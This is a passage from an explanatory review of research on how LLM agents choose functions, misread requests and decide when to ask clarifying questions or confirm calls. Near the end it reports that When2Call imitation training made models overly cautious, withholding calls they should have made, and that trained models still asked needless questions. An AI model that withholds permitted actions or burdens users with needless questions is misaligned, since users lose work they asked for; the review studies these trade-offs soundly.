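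Better retrieval also helped agents finish their tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 45.1% of the MCP-Universe tasks with SING and 35.0% with MCP-Zero. On MCP-Atlas, it passed 40.2% of tasks with SING and 34.0% with MCP-Zero, both far below the 65.2% it achieved when it received the right servers from the start.

A judge model sorted the MCP-Atlas failures by cause. With SING, the number of tasks that failed because the search returned no suitable function fell from 156 to 91, but total failures fell only from 329 to 299, so failures from other causes rose by 35. Shi and colleagues explain that more runs got far enough to fail at a later step. Their "tool-use error" category includes bad arguments and misread results as well as choosing the wrong function when the right one was available, so the figures do not show whether selection errors fell.

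### Choosing the function before filling in the arguments

A model may choose functions better if it doesn't have to write the arguments at the same time. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 729 questions in ten fields, including banking and aviation. The models had to choose from all the functions for the field, up to 100. In one test they wrote only the function names, in order, and in another they wrote complete calls.

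GPT-4o named the right functions for 91.9% of the questions but wrote fully correct calls for only 71.1%. The two figures come from different prompts, so the gap is only a rough measure of how often the arguments were the problem. Still, it suggests that choosing the wrong function accounted for a minority of GPT-4o's errors.

Song and colleagues then split the work into two steps. One model chose the functions, and then the same model or a different one wrote the calls, given only those functions. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three open models answered correctly.

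| Model writing the calls | Function names only | Complete calls, one step | Two steps, same model chooses | Two steps, GPT-4o chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.2 | 18.1 | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 82.3 | 16.0 | 55.4 | 60.2 |
| Command R 35B | 78.1 | 13.4 | 54.7 | 56.3 |

Splitting the task roughly tripled or quadrupled the scores, while letting GPT-4o choose the functions added less than five points. These models could already select the right functions for most questions, so a failure to understand the requests can't explain most of their errors in the one-step test. But Song and colleagues report only total accuracy for the two-step method, so its effect on selection errors is unknown. The method also fails if the first model leaves out the right function, because the second model never receives it.

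Another technique did improve the choice of functions directly. The prompt has the model start with the function that would complete the task, identify its missing arguments, and work backwards through the functions that could supply them. For the Friday request, this means starting with `cancel_event`, which needs an identifier, and adding `list_events` before it. On the 85 hardest questions, GPT-4o named the right functions 89.4% of the time, up from 61.1%, and the share of fully correct calls rose from 38.8% to 72.9%. These questions need several dependent calls, so many of the corrected errors were probably missing or misplaced steps rather than misread requests.

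### Rewriting the descriptions

If the functions' descriptions are at fault, a developer can rewrite them without changing the model or the request. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, tested this on a Microsoft workplace assistant that routes requests to nine "skills", which work like functions. Their program gives a language model a skill's description, requests that were wrongly sent to that skill, and requests that the skill should have received but didn't. The language model then writes a clearer description.

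The researchers used F1 to measure how well the assistant chose skills. F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. Precision is the share of requests sent to a skill that belong there, and recall is the share of requests belonging to a skill that reach it. With descriptions that people had tuned by hand, the assistant scored 79.4% on 372 test requests. When the researchers replaced one description at a time with an automatic rewrite, the average was 79.2%. Up to ten rounds of rewriting gave the same result as one. The main benefit was speed, since tuning one skill took two hours by hand and under four minutes with the program.

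Descriptions written from little more than the skill's name scored 78.4%, one point below the hand-tuned ones. Only one description was replaced at a time, and the other eight stayed hand-tuned, which limits how much each replacement could matter. Even with carefully worded descriptions, the assistant fell well short of perfect routing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rewriting on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 functions with short descriptions written for developers. Rewriting reduced selection errors mainly when the system also had to search for functions. When a retriever had to find the candidates first, one rewrite raised F1 by 4.45 points from about 71%. When the model chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 functions, F1 rose by less than one point from about 91%. The reference choices came from language model runs that nobody checked individually, so some of the remaining errors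 may be mistakes in the references.

On the fixed lists, rewriting the descriptions removed at most about a tenth of the shortfall, so unclear descriptions may explain few of the errors there. A better rewrite might have removed more.

Zhou and colleagues argue that no description can separate two skills whose purposes overlap. Their examples are an internal knowledge skill that overlaps with people search and a planning skill that overlaps with status reports. They write that rewriting failed to beat the hand-tuned descriptions for either skill, but their results show small improvements of 1.6 and 0.3 points. The argument is plausible, since some requests may suit either skill, but these two cases are weak evidence for it.

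Other researchers have used call records to improve tool descriptions. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) describes several such methods, including Play2Prompt, which uses the results of single calls, and DRAFT, which repeatedly collects results and revises the description. According to Zhou and colleagues, this work aims at completing tasks. A higher completion rate could come from better arguments as well as better choices of function.

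### Repairing calls in code

Zhuo and colleagues built Dr.Fix to repair misused library functions in code. It prompts a language model in four stages:

1. Detect: look for an incorrect use of a function, or answer "No Issue".
2. Classify: label the problem as intent misuse, hallucination, a missing item or a redundant one.
3. Reason: explain step by step how the call departs from the intended use.
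4. Fix: propose a correction that fits the function's purpose.

The prompt for each stage includes two worked examples. The test on Python function names included 103 misuses. The next table shows how many repairs in that test exactly matched the programmer's original code.

| Repair model | Plain prompt | Stages without the categories and examples | Full Dr.Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 66 | 71 |
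| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 55 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 14 | 48 | 52 |

For all three models, most of the improvement came from dividing the work into stages. Adding the categories and examples produced only four or five more matches. Exact matching may have rejected some good repairs.

Zhuo and colleagues don't report how many cases of intent misuse Dr.Fix repaired. Of the 103 misuses, 39 were intent misuse and 64 were of other types. If all 71 of GPT-4o's matches come from these cases, between 7 and 39 of them are repairs of intent misuse. With the plain prompt, the range is 0 to 31. These ranges overlap, so repairs of intent misuse may not have risen even though total repairs did.

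A repair system can also damage correct code. Zhuo and colleagues included 100 correct snippets and measured how many each model left unchanged. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o left 3% unchanged, while Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 left none. With Dr.Fix, the figures were 84% for GPT-4o, 67% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 46% for Llama 3.1.

Even the best of these rates could cause problems when most calls are already correct. If 100 of 1,000 function names were wrong, Dr.Fix, at GPT-4o's rates, would repair about 69 of them but wrongly flag about 144 of the 900 correct ones. Some of the resulting changes would be harmless, but a programmer would have to review them all or run tests to find out which.

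### Examples and further training

Examples can show a model when to use a function as well as what it does, but the experiments with SING and Dr.Fix don't isolate the effect of examples or show whether including examples of use in the prompt would reduce selection errors. SING uses generated example requests to build its network of goals, and Shi and colleagues compared it with systems that also search differently. Dr.Fix's examples show mistakes and corrections rather than ordinary use, and Zhuo and colleagues added or removed them together with the categories.

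Fine-tuning a model on function calls can raise total accuracy considerably. ToolAlpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-2-7B, completed 68.97% of the tasks in ToolAlpaca-single without feedback, twice the original model's 34.48%. Liu and colleagues don't give the selection error rates for this comparison. The training and test data come from the same project, which makes this a favourable test. AutoFeedback still helped after fine-tuning, raising the score to 87.93%.

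Training a model for function calling doesn't guarantee that it can choose the right function from a long list. In Song and colleagues' test, Gorilla v2, a 7-billion-parameter model with such training, chose correctly for 61.6% of the easy questions, which need one function, but only 0.5% of the medium ones, which need several. NexusRaven 13B, also trained for function calling, got 17.9% of all the questions right, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B got 84.7%. Some lists were too long for Gorilla's context window of about 4,000 tokens, but even the longest fit in NexusRaven's. Song and colleagues didn't test the same models before their specialised training, so the training may not have caused the low scores.

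Zhuo and colleagues compared Dr.Fix's code repairs with those of CodeBERT and CodeT5, two older models they had trained on programmers' corrections. On Java function names, CodeBERT produced 3 exact matches and CodeT5 produced 5, while GPT-4o with Dr.Fix produced 96. Both older models are much weaker than GPT-4o, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well training would work on a current model.

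### Helper agents chosen to fit the failures

Saeidi and colleagues use an agent's failures to decide what help it needs. Their system, FAMA, first runs the agent on a set of tasks. Four analysis agents, one for each of the paper's failure categories, then examine each failed run, and another agent decides on the main cause. FAMA then selects suitable helpers from a fixed set and runs the agent again with them. Different helpers extract the relevant policy rules, suggest functions, plan, verify decisions and store the user's recent messages.

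On τ-bench, FAMA most often recommended its memory and policy helpers. It therefore treated many failures as lost context or forgotten rules, even though misinterpretation was one of the two leading failure categories. The table shows the average percentage of τ-bench retail tasks completed over five runs. IRMA is an earlier system that uses all its helpers every time.

| Agent model | Plain function calling | ReAct | IRMA | FAMA |
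|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.9 | 17.2 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 38.0 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.7 | 43.5 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

FAMA scored highest with every model, but its lead depends heavily on the baseline. With Qwen2.5-72B, it was 24.5 points ahead of plain function calling and less than one point ahead of ReAct. On the airline tasks, ReAct beat FAMA with Qwen3-32B, 30.4% to 26.8%.

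The helpers all ran on Qwen2.5-72B, whatever the size of the main model. A 4-billion-parameter agent therefore used output from a model 18 times its size, which may explain part of its improvement. But IRMA's helpers ran on the same model, and FAMA still did better in the retail tests, so choosing fewer helpers seems to have been useful in itself.

Saeidi and colleagues counted the errors in each category only before they added the helpers. More tasks succeeded afterwards, but this may be only because the agents followed the shop's rules more closely. They may have misread requests as often as before.

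## Asking the user and confirming before the call

The user knows what the request meant, so the most direct remedy for a possible misreading is to ask. But questions take time, so researchers have tried to calculate when a question is worth the time, to detect ambiguous requests automatically, and to train models to ask. Several of these methods raised accuracy with few questions. However, most of the answers came from simulated users, and most of the methods depend on the model being uncertain about its interpretation.

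### When a question is worth its cost

Under the rule given earlier, an agent should ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the loss from asking, so the choice depends partly on whether the user can undo the call. Suppose a user with two meetings with Dana on Friday types "cancel my meeting with Dana", and earlier messages make the 3 pm meeting 90% likely to be the right one. Answering a question takes the user half a minute. If the calendar notifies everyone immediately, apologizing and rebooking after a wrong cancellation takes 20 minutes. If it delays the notices and offers an undo button, fixing the mistake takes one minute, provided the user notices it.

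| | With undo | Without undo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the call is wrong | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Expected loss from acting now | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 minutes | 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |
| Confidence needed to act | 50% | 97.5% |

No single confidence threshold suits both calendars. The agent would act in both cases at a threshold of 80% and ask in both at 95%.

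An undo button helps only if the user notices the mistake in time. If users notice half of the wrong cancellations, the expected loss with undo rises to 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20), or 1.05 minutes, and asking first becomes better. Acting first is better only if users notice at least 79% of the mistakes. They may well notice fewer when the service reports only success.

This calculation assumes that the answer settles the matter. Decision theorists use a more general measure, the value of information:

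VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. P(y) is the probability that the user answers question q with y, and b_y is the agent's beliefs after that answer. The agent asks q if VoI(q) is greater than the burden of asking it. Without undo, acting now has a value of −2 minutes and acting after a reliable answer has a value of 0, so the question is worth 2 minutes. Asking whether to include a message would have no value for choosing the meeting, because neither answer would change which one the agent cancels.

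### Tests of the rule

Ranking clarifying questions by the expected usefulness of their answers predates today's agents. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), for example, did this for questions about written posts. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The model estimates the probability of each possible intent, predicts the answers to candidate questions, and re-estimates those probabilities given each answer. It then asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if none is worth that burden.

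The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on incomplete requests to guess an animal, diagnose a disease, recommend a flight and shop online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and in one comparison their method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have ended the questioning. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each one.

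The exceptions came when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's scores on a mixture of the animal and disease games:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Fixed number of questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
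| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

With accurate probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, since it calls for a question only when the expected net gain is positive. The negative score in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated the benefit of its questions. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

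*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. In its program, REVOIR, a model proposes several possible user intents and simulates both how the user would answer a question and how they would react to an immediate attempt. REVOIR then asks or acts, depending on which has the higher net value.

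In a simulated household, REVOIR had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked, so extra questions don't guarantee a better result.

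The researchers also gave it ambiguous factual questions, sometimes with a simulated user who corrected wrong answers. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were possible. This is the behaviour needed in the undo example. However, the simulated user knew the true intent and saw every answer, while a calendar user may not notice that the wrong meeting is gone.

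More reasoning did not have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it requested very few clarifications at any reasoning setting above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

### Comparing several attempts

An agent needs some sign of doubt before it can weigh a question. One approach is to have the model attempt the same request several times and see whether the results differ. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, did this for short Python programs:

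1. The model writes test inputs, and a program makes many variations of them.
2. The model writes several solutions to the same request.
3. If all the solutions return the same outputs, the system accepts one of them.
4. If the outputs differ, the model compares the conflicting solutions and writes questions about the difference.
5. The system adds the answers to the request, and the model writes a final program.

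For "write a function to sort a list", some solutions might sort upwards and others downwards, so the model would ask about the order.

ClarifyGPT found 140 ambiguous requests among 427 exercises and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, with three assigned to each exercise. With their answers, GPT-4's success rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks about every request, reached only 73.77%.

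Mu and colleagues don't report how many questions were needless, but their figures suggest roughly nine to ten questions per additional exercise solved. The gain of 9.84 percentage points is equivalent to about 42 more exercises solved, for about 400 questions. This gain may be too optimistic, because the people answering could see each exercise's tests, including the expected outputs. An answer based on a test can give the model information that an ordinary user would not have thought to provide.

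API calls are simpler to compare, because a program can check whether function names and arguments match without executing anything. If six of ten sampled calls cancel `evt_204` and four cancel `evt_219`, the agent should ask which meeting the user means. If all ten cancel the same meeting but with differently worded messages, the agent probably doesn't need to ask.

This is a reason to estimate uncertainty separately for each argument, since a single figure for the whole call can't show whether the doubt concerns the meeting or the message. The simplest estimate is the share of sampled calls that agree on each value. The model's token probabilities could also be used, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided them because typos and text length often affect them. REVOIR instead has the model score how well each possible intent fits the conversation. In the household tests, keeping a separate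 estimate for each preference worked substantially better than scoring whole sets of preferences, though preferences are only a rough parallel to arguments.

Estimating each argument separately can mislead when arguments depend on each other. If half the sampled calls book a large room for Monday and half book a small room for Tuesday, treating the room and day as independent would give a 25% chance to a large room on Tuesday, which appears in none of the samples. One question about the day would settle both arguments.

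Uncertainty alone is also a poor basis for choosing which question to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains tool-using agents to ask questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. But asking why the user wants to cancel, for example, can reduce uncertainty without improving the call. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose clarifying questions by information gain instead of value, the agent's accuracy on the ambiguous factual questions was close to REVOIR's, but it asked the user considerably more questions.

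### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to recognise missing information, but it is hard to find incomplete requests whose missing details are known. *AskToAct* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) created them by removing details, such as the kind of food or the taxi company, from complete requests with known calls. The removed details served as the answers to the questions the model should ask. *AskToAct* also added mistakes, such as a repeated question, to some training conversations and followed them with corrections. The training signal in those conversations covered only the correction, so that the model would learn to recover without learning the mistake.

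The next table compares GPT-4o with LLaMA-2-7B before and after this training. "Recovered" is the percentage of missing details that the model obtained by asking, and "arguments" is a score out of 100 for correct functions, parameters and values in the final calls. The simulated users had six different personalities.

| | LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | LLaMA-2-7B, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of API: recovered | 69.1 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
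| Familiar kinds of API: arguments | 1.8 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| New kinds of API: recovered | 57.9 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| New kinds of API: arguments | 3.2 | 52.6 | 66.0 |

The untrained model already recovered more than half of the missing details, but inefficiently. On new kinds of API, such as multimedia tools, it took 5.09 rounds of questions per request, compared with 1.94 after training, so at least some of the skill of asking transferred to unfamiliar domains. The argument scores are weaker evidence of this, because the untrained model rarely produced a complete set of calls, and training may have raised the scores just by teaching it to write them.

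Zhang and colleagues also counted needless questions in 100 test conversations. Before training, the model asked for something the user had already stated in 25.4% of its turns, and repeated an earlier question in 19.9%. Training reduced both figures to about 9%, but the trained model still failed to clarify 26.8% of the missing details, and 11.5% of its turns were irrelevant to the request. Compared with training on ordinary conversations, training on conversations with corrections reduced the share of details the model missed but made irrelevant and imprecise questions more common.

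A model trained only on incomplete requests might learn to ask too often. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) therefore tested whether models could choose between calling a function, asking for a missing detail, saying that they can't help, and answering directly. A direct answer is always wrong in its 3,652 questions because the model can't know the information. GPT-4o chose correctly on 61.3% of a sample of 300 questions.

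They then trained two small models in two ways. The first taught the model to imitate the right response. The second, preference training, showed the model a right and a wrong response to the same request and rewarded it for favouring the right one. The figures below are percentages for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column covers BFCL tasks where a call is the right response.

| Training | Chose the right behaviour | Called a function when none was available | Wrote the right call |
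|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function-calling data | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 |
| The same, plus When2Call examples to imitate | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary data, then When2Call preference training | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 |

Imitation made the model better at withholding calls but worse at making them when it should. Preference training avoided this trade-off in the larger model but only reduced it in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the share of correct calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0%, compared with 51.7% with imitation. Ross and colleagues attribute such losses to models becoming too cautious about making calls. A test for needless questions must include both complete and incomplete requests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this by removing information from half of its tasks and scoring whether the agent asks for clarification only in that half.

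The HiL-Bench training, which rewarded useful questions, also carried over between database and software tasks, though Trinh and colleagues found smaller gains in the new domain than in the one the model had trained on. The reward added 0.3 for each relevant question, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added the share of the gaps that the model had found by the end.

In a task with four gaps, a relevant question about a new gap therefore scored 0.55. At these rates, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant (0.1 / 0.65). This threshold may suit a programmer who would otherwise lose hours to a wrong assumption, but most people would find an assistant that asks at such low odds tiresome.

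### Requirements and tests as statements of intent

Another approach is to restate the request, before the model writes any code, in a form that a program can check. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) tests a system that adds features to existing software. A user might ask, "I want to discover people to connect with." The system identifies what the request leaves out, such as who will use the feature and why, and a model supplies likely answers without consulting the user. The system then writes acceptance criteria, which state what should happen in a given situation, and turns them into tests that the code must pass.

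With GPT-4.1, the system succeeded in 89.2% of 288 runs, compared with 56.6% without the stage that interprets the request. Fahim and Ferrari examined the 31 failed runs and found none in which the model had written code for an entirely wrong problem. They attributed 20 failures to bad code despite correct inputs, 5 to selecting the wrong project files, and 6 to mistakes by the judge model that scored the results.

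This is only weak evidence that explicit requirements prevent misreadings. A model can misunderstand part of a request without solving an entirely wrong problem. Two of the failed runs calculated the wrong quantity, and five left out required operations. The scoring was also deliberately tolerant. Suggesting people by mutual friends, shared interests or location would all count as correct, though a real user might have wanted only one of these. Vague requests succeeded more often than well-formed ones (93.2% against 87.5%), which Fahim and Ferrari attribute to the wider range of acceptable results.

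Tests can also preserve a misreading. In the friend-finding example, one criterion requires that a user with no connections get an empty list. But a new user with no connections probably needs suggestions most, so code that passes this test would still disappoint that user.

The user might catch this if shown the tests. In 2022, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues introduced TiCoder, an early system that asks the user to approve or reject tests and uses the answers to filter and rank candidate programs. A person who can't read the code may still know whether a particular result is right. For the Friday request, an agent could ask, "Should your 10 am meeting with Dana still be there afterwards?" If the user says yes, the agent can rule out the call that cancels `evt_219`.

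ReqEvolve involves the user only after the feature works, because Fahim and Ferrari assume that people find it easier to comment on a prototype than to answer questions. They haven't yet tested this assumption with users. The approach also requires a safe place to try the result. ReqEvolve runs new features in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes do no lasting harm, but a live calendar doesn't have one.

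### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make large tests practical, but they are usually more helpful than people. The simulated human in HiL-Bench, for example, always knows the missing fact. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), which trains a code model to ask, assumes the answers are correct. Real users may not know the answer, may misread the question, or may give an answer as vague as the original request.

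Asking is less useful if users sometimes give wrong answers. In the calendar without undo, a reliable answer saves an expected 2 minutes. If users answer wrongly 5% of the time and the agent follows the answer, an expected loss of 1 minute remains (0.05 × 20), so the answer saves only 1 minute. The question is still worth asking if it takes half a minute, but a question about a mistake that wastes less time might not be.

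The available comparison doesn't show the expected gap between real and simulated users. In the ClarifyGPT experiments with GPT-4, success was 80.80% with human answers and 78.69% with simulated ones. But both the people and the simulated users could see the test cases, so neither had to recall or work out what they wanted. In the AskToAct experiments, the trained model recovered 83.8% of missing details from users who gave template answers and 79.5% from users with varied personalities. That drop is small, but a language model simulated both kinds of user, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may not capture partial or inconsistent answers or users' limited patience.

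Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, but the tenth question probably annoys a user more than the first. A tired user may also answer later questions carelessly, so an agent should first ask about the detail that would do the most harm if it guessed wrong.

### Confirming the pending call

All the methods for detecting doubt can fail when the model assigns too high a probability to a wrong reading. Suppose it gives the 10 am meeting a 99% chance of being the right one when the true chance is 60%. It estimates the expected loss from acting as 0.2 minutes (0.01 × 20), which is less than the loss from asking a question, so it acts. The real expected loss is 8 minutes (0.4 × 20). Sampling won't help either if every attempt cancels the same wrong meeting.

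Such confidence appears to be common. On the HiL-Bench database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.0 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7, although each task had about four gaps. Trinh and colleagues attributed 76–89% of the two models' reasoning failures to wrong beliefs, and this pattern changed little when the models could ask a human.

A developer can avoid this problem by requiring the user to confirm certain calls, however confident the model is. In AutoFeedback, the user judges the response after the call has taken effect, whereas a confirmation lets the user stop a harmful call before it runs. The developer can set this rule separately for each function, so that `cancel_event` always needs approval and `list_events` never does.

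The user then needs to see what the call will do. "Run `cancel_event` with `evt_219`?" means little to most people, while "Cancel your 10 am meeting with Dana on Friday and notify Dana?" lets them see the mistake. Ordinary code should build this sentence from the pending call and the calendar's record of the event. If the model wrote it from its interpretation of the request, it might describe the 3 pm meeting while the call cancelled the 10 am one.

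Whether a confirmation is worthwhile depends on how often users notice a wrong call. If e is the share of calls that are wrong, d the share of wrong calls that the user notices, L the loss from a wrong call and k the cost of reading the confirmation, it is worthwhile when

e × d × L > k

Suppose a wrong call wastes 20 minutes and a confirmation takes six seconds to read. If 5% of calls are wrong, the confirmation saves time overall as long as users notice more than 10% of the mistakes. If 1% are wrong, they have to notice more than half. Below 0.5%, it takes more time than it saves even if they notice every mistake. Confirmations therefore become harder to justify as models improve, except for calls where a mistake would be very damaging.

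The experiments with ClarifyGPT, REVOIR and the trained models give no estimate of d, because none of them had people approve pending calls. d probably falls as confirmations become routine. A user who has approved fifty correct calls in a row may approve the next one without reading it, and a wrong meeting time is easy to miss in an otherwise familiar sentence. Developers can limit this decline by reserving confirmations for calls that are hard to undo and putting the details most likely to be wrong, such as the time, at the start of the sentence.
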